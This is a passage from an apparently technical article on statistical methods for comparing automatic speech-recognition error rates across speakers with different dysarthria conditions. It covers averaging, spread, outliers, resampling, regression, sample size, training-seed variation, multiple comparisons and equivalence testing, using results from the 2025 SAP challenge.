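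The unadjusted gap is useful to the company only if the test speakers resemble its customers. The severity of speech problems in a test depends on recruitment as well as disease. SAP turned away people with PD whose speech sounded normal, and someone with ALS may sound very different if they record a few months later. If one group has more severe speech problems only because of whom the researchers recruited, that difference is a distortion to remove, for example by reweighting the results.

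Sentence difficulty raises the same issue. Herron and colleagues recommend using comparable sentences to measure how a group's pronunciation affects recognition, but not necessarily to measure how well a recogniser works in daily life, where groups may use different words. SAP gives people with Down syndrome simpler sentences. This may be reasonable in a test of everyday use if they speak that way at home, but it makes their pronunciation look easier to recognise than it would if they read the same sentences as people with PD.

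Researchers who adjust for severity need a measure of it that is not based on recognition errors. If they matched speakers by Whisper's error rate, Whisper would necessarily show no gap between conditions, and any recogniser with similar weaknesses would show a smaller gap. Clinicians' ratings avoid this problem, provided that a given score represents the same severity in every condition.

Adjustment cannot make up for groups with no speakers, and the inventory by Muller and colleagues has speakers for only 33 of 90 combinations of language and condition.

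## What group averages and spread conceal

Even in a well-matched comparison, researchers have to condense dozens of individual error rates into one or two numbers per group, and different ways of doing this can give different results. In the 2025 challenge, Whisper's error rates for PD and ALS were almost equal by one kind of average and about two percentage points apart by another.

### Averaging over words or over people

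A pooled average divides all of a group's errors by all of its words. A speaker average is the mean of the speakers' individual error rates, so every person counts equally, however much they recorded. Suppose one person records 900 words with a WER of 5% and another records 100 words with a WER of 50%. The pooled average is 9.5% (95 errors in 1,000 words), but the speaker average is 27.5%.

The two averages agree if everyone records the same number of words. The pooled average is lower if people with high error rates record less than the others, which may well happen if speaking tires them.

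On the second hidden test set of 2025, Whisper's pooled averages for PD and ALS differed by only 0.21 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also give speaker averages from the same transcripts, and these differ by 2.18 points, about ten times as much (18.47% for PD and 16.29% for ALS). The speaker average for PD is higher than the pooled average because people with PD who had high error rates tended to contribute fewer words to the test. In the ALS group, people with high error rates contributed slightly more.

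Both averages are correct, but the pooled average describes a collection of speech, while the speaker average estimates what a new member of the group can expect. Herron and colleagues recommend the speaker average for comparing groups. They add that recordings by the same person are not independent, so a statistical test that treats each one as separate evidence will overstate the certainty of its result. They also cite one study that instead recommends averaging over recordings because it is simpler.

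Averaging over recordings can distort a comparison of conditions. In the 41-speaker test by Nguyen and colleagues, seven people with Down syndrome supplied 1,066 recordings and ten people with ALS supplied 522. If every recording counted equally, a person with Down syndrome would have, on average, about three times as much influence on the overall result as a person with ALS. Averaging over speakers instead gives someone who recorded 20 words the same weight as someone who recorded 5,000, although the error rate for 20 words is much less certain.

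Neither average necessarily describes a typical person. The median does this better, because half the group has a lower error rate and half has a higher one. An upper percentile shows how high error rates get for the people a recogniser serves worst. If the 90th percentile is 40%, about one person in ten has an error rate above 40%.

The mean and the median can be far apart in groups of people with dysarthria. *Long-term effects of subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation on speech in Parkinson's disease* includes a group of patients whose mean speech intelligibility was 70% with medication and brain stimulation both active. The median was 80%, and individual scores ranged from 28% to 92%. A few very low scores pulled the mean ten points below the median.

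### What the standard deviations leave open

Zheng and colleagues published standard deviations for the two conditions, but not medians or percentiles. A standard deviation measures how far a group's members typically are from its mean. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation divided by the mean, which shows the spread relative to the error rate.

| Group and system | Speaker average (WER) | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
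|---|---|---|---|
| PD, original Whisper | 18.47% | 19.33 points | 1.05 |
| PD, winning system | 9.61% | 14.01 points | 1.46 |
| ALS, original Whisper | 16.29% | 10.32 points | 0.63 |
| ALS, winning system | 5.05% | 3.30 points | 0.65 |

If the winning system had removed the same share of everyone's errors, the mean and standard deviation would have fallen by the same share. For ALS, they roughly did. For PD, the mean fell by 48% but the standard deviation by only 28%, so the benefit was uneven, and some people with PD probably gained much less than others.

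An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 38 of the 50 test speakers had PD, in line with PD's share of the test audio. If 34 of them had a WER of 5% and the other four had 49%, the mean would be 9.6% and the standard deviation 13.7 points, very close to the published figures. The recogniser would then work as well for a typical person with PD as it does on average for people with ALS, and the whole gap between the two conditions would come from four people.

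The same four people could account for the original Whisper's figures. If 34 people had an error rate of 12% and four had 74%, the mean would be 18.5% and the standard deviation 19.3 points. In this example, the winning system would have removed 58% of the errors for the 34 people and 34% for the other four.

However, quite different groups would also fit the published figures. The table shows three invented groups of 38 people with almost identical means and standard deviations.

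| Error rates in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | People above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people at 5%, 4 at 49% | 9.6% | 13.7 points | 5% | 4 |
| 37 people at 7.4%, 1 at 92% | 9.6% | 13.7 points | 7.4% | 1 |
| 27 people at 1%, 11 at 31% | 9.7% | 13.8 points | 1% | 11 |

Real error rates would vary more smoothly, but the problem is the same. Depending on the group, the typical person with PD could have a lower or higher error rate than the average person with ALS, and the recogniser could be failing one person or eleven.

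A standard deviation works best for data that spread evenly around the mean, as heights do. Error rates cannot go below zero, and most people have low rates while a few have much higher ones. A bell curve with the PD group's mean and standard deviation under the winning system would put a quarter of the people below zero.

Because error rates cannot fall below zero, the standard deviation also tends to shrink as a recogniser improves and most people's rates cluster near zero. The fall from 19.33 to 14.01 points for PD is therefore not evidence that the winning system's accuracy is more equal across people.

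Relative spread has the opposite problem. If nine people have a WER of 1% and one has 10%, the relative spread is 1.42, almost as high as for the PD group, although the recogniser works well for all ten. If a recogniser gets 60% of each person's words wrong, both measures of spread are zero.

Percentiles avoid these problems but become unreliable in small groups. In the group of 38 with four people at 49%, the 90th percentile is either 49% or about 18%, depending on which of two common rules the software uses, because a tenth of 38 is not a whole number. Reporting that four of the 38 people had a WER above 20%, or plotting every person's error rate, is clearer.

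### Did ALS improve more because its speakers varied less?

Fine-tuning helped more with ALS than with PD, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the ALS speakers in the test varied less. The ALS speakers' error rates did vary less, but a low spread does not by itself explain a lower mean. If everyone in a group starts with a WER of 16%, fine-tuning could bring them all down to 5% or leave them all at 16%.

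The explanation would be more plausible if people with ALS sounded alike, because training on some of them would then improve recognition of the others. The standard deviations can't show this because they describe error rates, not speech. A person with a very nasal voice and a person who speaks extremely slowly could both have a WER of 16%. Researchers would have to compare the speech itself, or test whether training on a few people with ALS improves recognition of others with ALS more than the same amount of PD training does for others with PD.

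Variability could also matter because a few extreme speakers can dominate a group's average. In the invented PD group with four people at 49%, those four account for more than half of the mean, so how much the group improves depends heavily on whether fine-tuning works for them. Zheng and colleagues mention speakers in their data who are likely to have this effect, including the seven people with very long runs of stutters, people with spasticity, and people who spoke extremely fast or slowly. They do not report how many of these people were in the test.

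Even so, the four extreme speakers would not explain the whole difference in that example. The winning system removed 58% of the errors for the other 34 people with PD, but 69% for people with ALS.

The 41-speaker test allows a rough check of the suggestion that recognition improves more for ALS because ALS speakers vary less. Its PD and ALS groups were almost the same size, and before fine-tuning the speaker interval was wider for ALS, so the ALS speakers probably varied more. Yet fine-tuning removed a slightly larger share of the errors for ALS (42% against 37%). That difference is too small to prove much, but it doesn't support the suggestion.

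The low spread for ALS in 2025 may also be an accident of sampling. If 38 of the 50 speakers had PD, at most 12 had ALS. Suppose one in ten people with ALS has an extremely high error rate. About 35% of random groups of ten would then include none of these people, and the mean and spread for those groups would be too low. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their 41-speaker result and their worse official score to the small number of very hard-to-recognise speakers among the 41.

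How much people with ALS vary also depends on when researchers record them. *Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Eshghi, Yunusova and colleagues, 2022) followed 166 people in the United States and Canada. Each person read sentences aloud, and a listener who did not know the diagnosis wrote down the words. The table compares the first and last sessions, which were about nine months apart on average. "Bulbar onset" means the disease began in the muscles used for speaking and swallowing, and "spinal onset" means it began elsewhere in the body.

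| Group | Mean intelligibility, first session | Standard deviation | Mean intelligibility, last session | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 people | 97.0% | 4.0 points | 86.6% | 24.5 points |
| Bulbar onset (30 people) | 92.9% | 6.1 points | 57.5% | 33.4 points |
| Spinal onset (136 people) | 97.8% | 2.8 points | 92.2% | 17.7 points |

At the first session, nearly all of these people were easy to understand. By the last, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and the standard deviation was six times as large. These scores come from human listeners, but a recogniser's error rates would very likely spread out similarly. SAP's entry requirements also exclude people at both extremes. The small spread among its ALS speakers is therefore weak evidence about people with ALS in general.

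### Changes within one person

A person's error rate can change from one recording session to the next. If each speaker takes part only once, the spread within a group combines lasting differences between people with temporary changes within them:

Observed variance = variance between people + variance within a person

The variance in a group's recognition accuracy (the square of the standard deviation) combines differences between speakers with changes in each speaker from session to session. A single session per person cannot separate the two, so researchers need to record the same people repeatedly.

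Cave (2024), in *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied three people in the United Kingdom as they talked with a friend or partner while Relate, a Google app trained on each person's voice, displayed captions. For a woman he calls Pam, the WER ranged from 38.2% to 53.2% over ten sessions, although her clinical grade for intelligibility was the same each time he tested it. The ranges for the other two people were 33.6–42.5% and 30.6–34.5%.

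The standard deviation of Pam's ten results is 4.3 points. If people with PD varied that much between sessions, this variation would account for only about 5% of the variance among the PD speakers tested with the original Whisper, and most of the spread would reflect lasting differences between people. This estimate is rough because it applies one woman's results to people with a different disease. Part of her variation also probably came from what she talked about, since the app had particular trouble with names.

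In *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (2023), Lea, Yee and colleagues at Apple compared recordings from different days in a larger group. They recorded 32 people with dysarthria in five sessions and counted how many of 50 common phrases, such as "Scroll up", each system identified. The "phrase matcher" in the table is their system, which compares a new recording with examples the person has already recorded.

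| System and severity | Same session, microphone near | Same session, microphone farther away | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's recogniser, mild | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Apple's recogniser, moderate | 52% | 45% | 46% |
| Apple's recogniser, severe | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Phrase matcher, mild | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Phrase matcher, moderate | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| Phrase matcher, severe | 94% | 80% | 68% |

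Apple's general recogniser did about as well on other days as in the same session with the microphone farther away. For people with severe dysarthria, the phrase matcher's accuracy fell from 94% to 68% when it had to recognise phrases from another day. A test that uses recordings from a single session can therefore greatly overstate how well a personal system will work for these speakers. But these figures are group averages, which would stay the same if accuracy on other days rose for some people and fell by the same amount for others.

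Fatigue is a likely cause of such changes, but its effect on error rates is hard to isolate. Two of the three people in Cave's study found recording phrases for the app tiring, and one had to take regular breaks because fatigue affected her voice. Cave did not compare people's error rates when rested and when tired.

Levodopa can change the speech of people with PD within hours, though studies disagree about how much. In Sandström, Hägglund and colleagues (2015), *Speech intelligibility in Parkinson's disease patients with zona incerta deep brain stimulation*, 41 listeners transcribed sentences that 11 Swedish patients had spoken without medication and again about an hour and a half later, after a larger dose than usual. One patient's intelligibility rose from 81.0% to 98.2%, while another's fell from 98.6% to 89.4%.

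These individual results are uncertain because each score is based on about three sentences, and patients said different sentences in the two conditions. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The results section reports that five patients improved and three got worse, but the abstract reports four and one. The reported group average rose from 87.4% to 93.0%, yet the patients' individual scores average about 90% in both conditions.

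Other studies of levodopa measured features of the voice. *Short-term effect of dopaminergic medication on speech in early-stage Parkinson's disease* found no change, even in patients whose movement clearly improved. *Digital speech biomarkers can measure acute effects of levodopa in Parkinson's disease* found changes in how much pitch varied and in how loudness changed during speech. In *Dopaminergic Treatment Effects on Dysarthric Speech*, a study of 50 people with advanced PD, women could hold a vowel for longer after taking the drug. Thies, Mallick and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic speech analysis combined with machine learning reliably predicts the motor state* that whether levodopa improves speech is still debated. A longer vowel or more varied pitch does not necessarily mean fewer recognition errors, so to measure the drug's effect on recognition, researchers would have to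 run the same recogniser on the same people with and without medication.

Disease progression has the clearest effect. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) followed four people with ALS from Google's Project Euphonia. As their speech declined, error rates rose with all three recognisers tested: a general one, one fine-tuned on about 1,200 other people with impaired speech, and one trained on each person's early recordings. One person went from moderate dysarthria to practically no speech in about six months. The researchers chose these four partly because recognition had worsened for them, so the study cannot show how common such a decline is.

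Newer training recordings recovered part of the lost accuracy. For two of the people, the researchers replaced half of the early recordings with recent ones, keeping the total amount of personal training speech the same. In the most severe stage, this lowered the WER by 14 to 32 points for one person and 10 to 15 points for the other (95% confidence intervals). An error rate for someone with ALS therefore depends on when they are tested and, for a personal system, on how old the training recordings are.

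Scoring rules can make a decline look smaller than it is. During Cave's study, the speech of a man he calls Bob went from about half understandable to only occasional recognisable words. The WER on his speech was 40.0% in the last session before the clinical grade changed and between 40.8% and 42.5% afterwards. But Cave excluded phrases he could not transcribe himself, so more of the hardest phrases probably dropped out of the score as Bob's speech got worse.

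### Whether to drop outlier speakers

Herron and colleagues advise researchers to consider removing speakers with extreme error rates, because many groups in fairness tests are small and one unusually high rate can shift a group's average for reasons unrelated to the characteristic under study. In their analysis of Fair-speech, some speakers had an average WER above 100%, which they considered more likely to reflect something peculiar to those speakers than the recogniser's general quality. They removed everyone whose error rate was more than three standard deviations from the mean.

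This can be reasonable in a study of gender or ethnicity. In an example from Herron and colleagues, one man in 20 in a test has PD but only one woman in 100 does. The recogniser might seem worse for men only because more of them have PD, and removing the people with PD would make the comparison fairer. But in a test of dysarthric speech, researchers often most need to learn about the people with very high error rates. Herron and colleagues say they did not consider people with health conditions, so their advice may not apply to such tests.

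The rule they used also gives odd results in skewed groups. In the invented group with 34 people at 5% and four at 49%, the four are 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so they stay. If only three people had a WER of 49% and the other 35 had 5%, the three would be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Removing them under the rule would lower the group's average from 8.5% to 5% and leave no spread, so the recogniser would appear to work equally well for everyone.

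In a group of ten or fewer, nobody can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme their error rate. If researchers applied the exclusion rule separately to each condition, it could remove someone from a large PD group but never from an ALS group of ten. The comparison would then favour PD simply because more people with PD took part.

Researchers have good reasons to exclude some recordings, such as a broken microphone or a transcript that belongs to another file. They can check for these problems without using the recogniser's errors. Lea and colleagues checked EasyCall, an Italian collection of dysarthric speech, and left out 14% of the recordings because they were cut off or contained another person's voice. Even these checks need care, since slow speakers may be more likely to have their recordings cut off.

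A very high error rate is a valid result if the recording and transcript are sound. Researchers who worry that someone had a bad day can record that person again. They can also report the median, which a few extreme speakers hardly affect, but they should also report how many speakers had high error rates. In the invented group with four people at 49%, the median would still be 5% if the recogniser got every word wrong for those four.

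## How many speakers a comparison needs

The organisers of the 2025 challenge randomly chose 50 people for each of two hidden test sets, and each set had about 8,000 scored recordings. Zheng and colleagues report that the original Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 14.97% on the first set and 17.82% on the second. Because the sets contained different people, chance alone could easily produce this gap. If error rates have a standard deviation of 18 points between people, which is close to Whisper's figure for PD, two random groups of 50 will differ by nearly three points on average.

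Comparisons between conditions usually rest on far fewer than 50 people per group.

### More people or more recordings

A group's average is uncertain for two reasons. The test includes only some of the people who have the condition, and each of them recorded only some of the sentences they might have said. The standard error measures how far the average typically falls from the true average for everyone with the condition. If n people make m recordings each, it is:

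Standard error = √(B² / n + W² / (n × m))

B is the standard deviation of error rates between people, and W is the standard deviation of one person's recordings around their own error rate. Extra recordings per person shrink only the second term. The table is based on assumed values of 14 points for B and 25 points for W.

| People | Recordings per person | Total recordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
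| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.4 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.5 points |

An average from 10 people with 10,000 recordings is much less certain than one from 40 people with 400 recordings. Herron and colleagues make the same point and criticise two studies of Dutch speech that claimed statistically significant results from a handful of speakers. Those studies probably made that claim because they counted recordings instead of speakers.

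### Resampling whole speakers

A speaker interval shows how much a result depends on who took part. Researchers can calculate one in four steps:

1. Count the errors and words for each speaker.
2. Draw speakers at random until the new group is as large as the original, putting each person back after the draw. Some people will appear more than once and others not at all. Everyone drawn brings all of their recordings.
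3. Calculate the new group's error rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% speaker interval.

Suppose a group has four people with error rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 28%, which average 10%. The person with the 28% rate is missing from 32% of the possible draws and appears at least twice in 26%. The speaker interval runs from 3% to 22%.

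Resampling single recordings would give a much narrower interval. If each of the four people had recorded 125 ten-word sentences, nearly every draw of 500 recordings would include about 125 from the person with the 28% rate. The interval would be roughly 9% to 11%, which describes these four people well but is almost no help in predicting the rate for a fifth. The real stroke group in the 41-speaker test was similar, with 508 recordings from four people and a speaker interval of 3% to 17%.

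Even a speaker interval is too optimistic for a group this small. It is based only on the people who took part, so in the example it could never go above 28%, however hard other speakers are to recognise.

To compare two groups, researchers should resample both, subtract one average from the other each time, and take the interval of the differences. Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute. Before fine-tuning, Nguyen and colleagues measured a CER of 7.51% for PD (3.21–13.29) and 14.73% for Down syndrome (10.12–19.74). These intervals overlap, but a rough calculation from their widths gives an interval for the difference of just above zero to about 14 points, so the difference may well be statistically significant.

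Resampling by speaker makes little difference when each person contributes only one or two recordings. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tried both methods on 8,998 recordings from 6,048 people with various accents, and the interval widths differed by only 3–4%. The choice matters a great deal for SAP data because each participant records hundreds of phrases.

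### A regression with a speaker effect

Another way to account for differences between people is to include them in a statistical model. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression. "Mixed-effects" means that the model combines fixed effects, such as the group being studied, with random effects for the people who happened to take part. For each recording, the model is:

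C ~ Poisson(λ)

log(λ) = log(N) + μ + r + θx

- **C** is the number of word errors in the recording. The model treats it as a random count with an average of λ. A Poisson distribution suits word errors because, like WER, it has no upper limit.
- **log(N)** is the logarithm of the number of words in the reference transcript. Including it means that a sentence twice as long should have twice as many errors.
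- **μ** is the group effect, with one value for each group. If two groups' values differ by 0.2, one group's error rate is e^0.2, or 1.22, times the other's.
- **r** is the speaker effect, with one value for each person. The values come from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates its standard deviation, σ. All of a person's recordings share the same r.
- **θx** stands for covariates, which are other recorded characteristics such as age, gender or severity. Each characteristic x has its own weight θ.

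For example, if a group's typical WER is 5%, a speaker's r is 0.4, and there are no covariates, the expected number of errors in a ten-word sentence is 10 × 0.05 × e^0.4, or about 0.75 instead of 0.5.

To test for a gap, researchers fit the model with and without the group effect and check whether including it improves the fit to the errors more than expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which two groups, each with 5,000 ten-word recordings, had the same true error rate. The usual method compared the groups' pooled error rates and used a bootstrap interval that ignored who was speaking. A sound method should have falsely detected a gap in about 5% of the simulations.

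| Speakers per group | σ | False gaps, usual method | False gaps, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

Every row had the same number of recordings. As the number of speakers fell and the differences between them grew, the usual method more often detected gaps that did not exist. The differences in the last row are still modest for dysarthric speech. A σ of 0.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 42% of the mean, whereas the figures from the 2025 challenge ranged from 63% to 146%. In a test with a few dozen speakers who vary that much, the usual method would probably detect false gaps even more often.

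Liu and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They compared men and women on LibriSpeech's two standard test sets of audiobook recordings, which have 40 and 33 speakers. With the usual method, the gaps were significant but in opposite directions. Men's error rate was 0.86 times women's on the first set (95% interval 0.76–0.97) and 1.34 times on the second (1.23–1.46). With the regression, the ratios were similar but the intervals were much wider, at 0.67–1.14 and 0.93–1.76, so neither gap was significant.

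A second simulation added a confounder that raised the expected number of errors by about 11% wherever it was present. When it affected 90% of the recordings in one group and 10% in the other, the usual method found a gap between the groups in 83.3% of runs. The regression with the confounder as a covariate found one in 5.1%. The usual method's results were not entirely false alarms, because the first group did have more errors, but it would be a mistake to attribute those extra errors to group membership.

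Liu and colleagues simulated errors with the same kind of equation they then fitted, which favours the regression. Errors on dysarthric speech may fit the equation less well. A recogniser stuck in a loop can add thousands of words, far more than a Poisson distribution allows for. The model also assumes that speakers vary equally in both groups. Suppose the median error rate is 5% in both groups, but σ is 0.5 in one and 1 in the other. The average error rates are then 5.7% and 8.2%, and a single group effect cannot describe both the equal medians and the unequal averages.

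Resampling speakers requires fewer assumptions than the regression for a simple comparison of averages. The regression is more useful when researchers also want to adjust for severity or sentence difficulty.

### Calculating the number of speakers

Before recording, researchers can estimate how many speakers they need. With n speakers in each of two groups, and between-speaker standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂, the standard error of the difference between the group means is √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n).

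By the usual 5% standard, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that large, half of all tests will miss it, because the measured gap is as likely to come out too small as too large. To detect the gap in 80% of tests, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / gap²

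Herron and colleagues give the example of a 10-point gap and a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups. The formula gives 7.85 × 450 / 100, or about 35 people per group, as they report. They call the test one-sided, meaning it checks for a gap in only one direction. But a one-sided test has a threshold of 1.64 instead of 1.96 and needs only about 28 people per group. Their figure of 35 is right for a two-sided test, which is better for comparing conditions because either group might have the higher error rate.

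For the best system of 2025, the speaker averages for PD and ALS differed by 4.56 points, with standard deviations of 14.01 points for PD and 3.30 for ALS. Detecting a true gap of that size would take about 78 people per group. Because the PD speakers varied so much more, a test with 92 people with PD and 22 with ALS would detect it equally well with fewer people overall. Relying on that smaller total would be risky, though, because the low standard deviation for ALS comes from a very small group.

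Planning a test around a gap measured in a small study is also risky, because the true gap may be smaller. The number of speakers needed grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many speakers.

| True gap | People per group, standard deviations of 14.0 and 3.3 points | People per group, both standard deviations 15 points |
|---|---|---|
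| 10 points | 16 | 35 |
| 5 points | 65 | 141 |
| 3 points | 181 | 392 |
| 2 points | 407 | 883 |

The smallest numbers in the table are the least reliable. The formula assumes that group averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for 16 people if one or two of them have extreme error rates.

### How certain the 2025 gap was

Zheng and colleagues do not report how many people with each condition were in the test. If 38 of the 50 had PD, in line with their share of the audio, and six had ALS, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.6 points.

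The training and development data allow a better estimate. *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging* (Ducorroy and Riad, 2025) lists 279 people with PD and 70 with ALS among the 421 speakers in those two sets. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which used a slightly different release, reports that about 74% of the data came from people with PD and 14% from people with ALS. People with PD made up 66% of the speakers but supplied about 74% of the audio because they recorded more per person.

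The organisers chose test speakers without regard to condition, so the second test set probably had about 33 people with PD and eight with ALS. With those numbers, the gap has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 9.9 points. The interval includes zero, so the test does not establish that the winning system works better for ALS than for PD.

The exact counts don't affect this conclusion. Even if all 50 speakers had either ALS or PD, in the most favourable proportions, the standard error would have been 2.45 points and the interval would still have included zero. With 33 and eight people, the gap would be barely significant in a one-sided test, but researchers could justify that test only if they had predicted better results for ALS in advance. Most of the training speech came from people with PD, so the natural prediction was better results for PD.

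SAP now has enough people for a better test. Muller and colleagues report that even its smallest group, stroke, has 97 speakers, which is more than the 78 calculated for PD and ALS. But developers want most of these people's recordings for training. Moure and colleagues avoided this conflict by rotating which people they used for training and testing, so all 437 could count as test speakers. Even the whole collection is too small to detect some gaps. Detecting the original Whisper's 2.18-point gap between PD and ALS would take about 790 people per group, far more than SAP has for either condition.

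### Differences between training runs

A speaker interval describes one trained recogniser. If developers retrain it on the same data, it will make somewhat different errors, because training involves random choices such as the order of the recordings. A number called the seed determines these choices.

Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a small IBM speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed. They tested all six versions on Fair-speech, the collection of voice commands that Herron and colleagues reanalysed. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, WER varied by 4.68 points between the versions, while the 95% interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide.

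That comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the seed, because Ginjala and colleagues had no speaker labels for Fair-speech and had to resample single recordings. Resampling speakers would have given a wider interval. More importantly, they found that a larger test does not solve the problem. When they nearly quadrupled the recordings in a separate test of accents, the interval for one version became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

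Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the problem either. The six versions' error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on new audiobook recordings, but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech.

Ginjala and colleagues derive a rule for comparing two systems, each trained once. They divide the WER gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by the overall WER. For ethnicity in Fair-speech, they find that this ratio must differ between the systems by more than 0.30 to exceed the variation between seeds. If both systems have an overall WER of 10%, one system's gap must be more than three percentage points larger than the other's. The threshold is a rough guide because it comes from only six training runs.

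It is unclear how far these results apply to dysarthric speech. The study covered demographic groups and one family of models, and the variation was large mainly when the test speech differed from the training speech. A recogniser fine-tuned and tested on SAP might vary much less. But someone with very severe dysarthria may sound unlike anyone in the training set.

In their work on SAP, Ducorroy and Riad fine-tuned Whisper 30 times with different training settings. On part of the development set, the resulting models had WERs as high as 16.9%, compared with 15.0% for a standard fine-tuned model. Averaging the models' weights lowered WER to 13.2%. They varied the settings as well as the random seed and did not report results by condition, so we can't tell from their results how much a gap between conditions depends on the seed.

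Developers rarely check whether a gap in error rates between conditions persists when a model is retrained. The documentation of dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-all*, a recogniser fine-tuned on most of SAP, gives error rates for four conditions and states that they come from a single seed, with no estimate of the variation. Training several versions with different seeds and reporting the gap for each would show whether it persists.

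### Chance findings among many comparisons

Five conditions form ten pairs. If a recogniser worked equally well for all five and researchers tested each pair at the 5% level, they would have a nearly 30% chance of finding at least one significant gap. Adding severity bands, more recognisers or a second accuracy measure raises that chance further.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten pairs, each must meet a 0.5% threshold. This makes false findings rare but requires more people, about 133 per group instead of 78 in the example of PD and ALS. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant, which suits a broad search for problems that researchers will recheck later.

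Moure and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for 50 comparisons of models and instructions. They also analyzed groups of speakers separately and found that adding clinical profiles to a fine-tuned model helped people with Down syndrome (p = 0.044) and people with mild dysarthria (p = 0.033). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if there were no real difference. These two comparisons belong to a set of seven, covering four conditions and three severity bands, and do not seem to be among the 50 that were corrected. Neither result would be significant after correction for seven comparisons, and people with Down syndrome made only about 3% of the recordings. The two results justify further testing but are not enough to support using profiles with these groups.

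Ranking many small groups creates a similar problem, because the lowest-ranked group is often there partly by chance. When Herron and colleagues divided the Fair-speech speakers by all their recorded characteristics at once, Whisper did worst on a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did much better on Native Hawaiians as a whole than on Black speakers. They warn that extreme results can reach statistical significance with very few speakers, so this kind of search easily leads to false conclusions.

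The same may apply to the order of the conditions in SAP. In the 41-speaker test, stroke had the highest error rate of the five conditions. On a different set of 48 speakers, which may partly overlap with the first, dys-asr measured average WERs of 21.8% for Down syndrome, 18.5% for cerebral palsy, 15.2% for stroke and 4.4% for ALS. The median WER, however, was higher for cerebral palsy than for Down syndrome. Each of these groups had between nine and 13 people. The error rate for ALS is clearly lower than the rest, but the order of the other three could easily change in another test.

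Narrower groups can reveal problems that are hidden in a broad average, but they soon use up the available speakers. Dividing each of the five conditions into three severity bands makes 15 groups. At 78 people per group, the comparison would need 1,170 speakers, which is nearly everyone in SAP, and they would have to be spread evenly across the groups.

Deciding on the main comparison before seeing any results also helps. Nguyen and colleagues set pass or fail rules in advance and tested possible improvements on speakers they had not used to choose those improvements. Many gains on the 41 speakers were smaller than the uncertainty between speakers, and those gains rarely recurred with other speakers or on the hidden test.

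### Why a missing difference does not show equality

A test can fail to find a gap because there is none or because it had too few speakers. The 2025 interval of −0.7 to 9.9 points is consistent with equal accuracy for PD and ALS, but also with an error rate nearly ten points higher for PD. This evidence is too weak to establish either equal accuracy or a gap.

Herron and colleagues define a recogniser as fair to a group if the group's error rate does not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from the overall rate. Taken literally, this means almost any recogniser would pass with four speakers per condition, and a developer could make a system "fairer" by testing fewer people. They urge researchers to be open about uncertainty, but their definition does not distinguish a small gap from a poorly measured one.

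An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any gap is too small to matter. Researchers choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and run two one-sided tests to rule out larger gaps in either direction. Both tests succeed only if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. For the winning system of 2025, that interval runs from about 0.1 to 9.0 points, so the test could support a claim of equal accuracy only if a nine-point gap did not matter.

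Moure and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model had equivalent error rates with correct and incorrect clinical profiles, using an equivalence test with a margin of half a percentage point. They could use such a narrow margin because the model transcribed the same recordings with both kinds of profile, so differences between speakers largely cancelled out.

A comparison of two conditions involves different people, so differences between speakers don't cancel out. Suppose a recogniser has the same true average error rate for PD and ALS, and its error rates have the same standard deviations as the 2025 winner's. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under two points, researchers would need about 444 people per group, more than SAP has for any condition. For a margin of five points they would need 71 per group, which is feasible, but users would have to accept that five more wrong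 words in every hundred are unimportant.

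## What equitable performance can mean

Measuring a gap exactly does not settle whether it is acceptable, because that depends on what a fair recogniser should achieve, and the same results can meet one sensible standard and fail another. For the 2025 challenge, Zheng and colleagues report that the WER for PD fell from 17.09% with the original Whisper to an average of 10.06% with the five best systems, while the WER for ALS fell from 16.88% to 7.36%. Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew from 0.21 to 2.70 percentage points. The test had too few speakers to show that the new gap is real, but the figures are still useful for comparing standards.

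### The standards applied to one result

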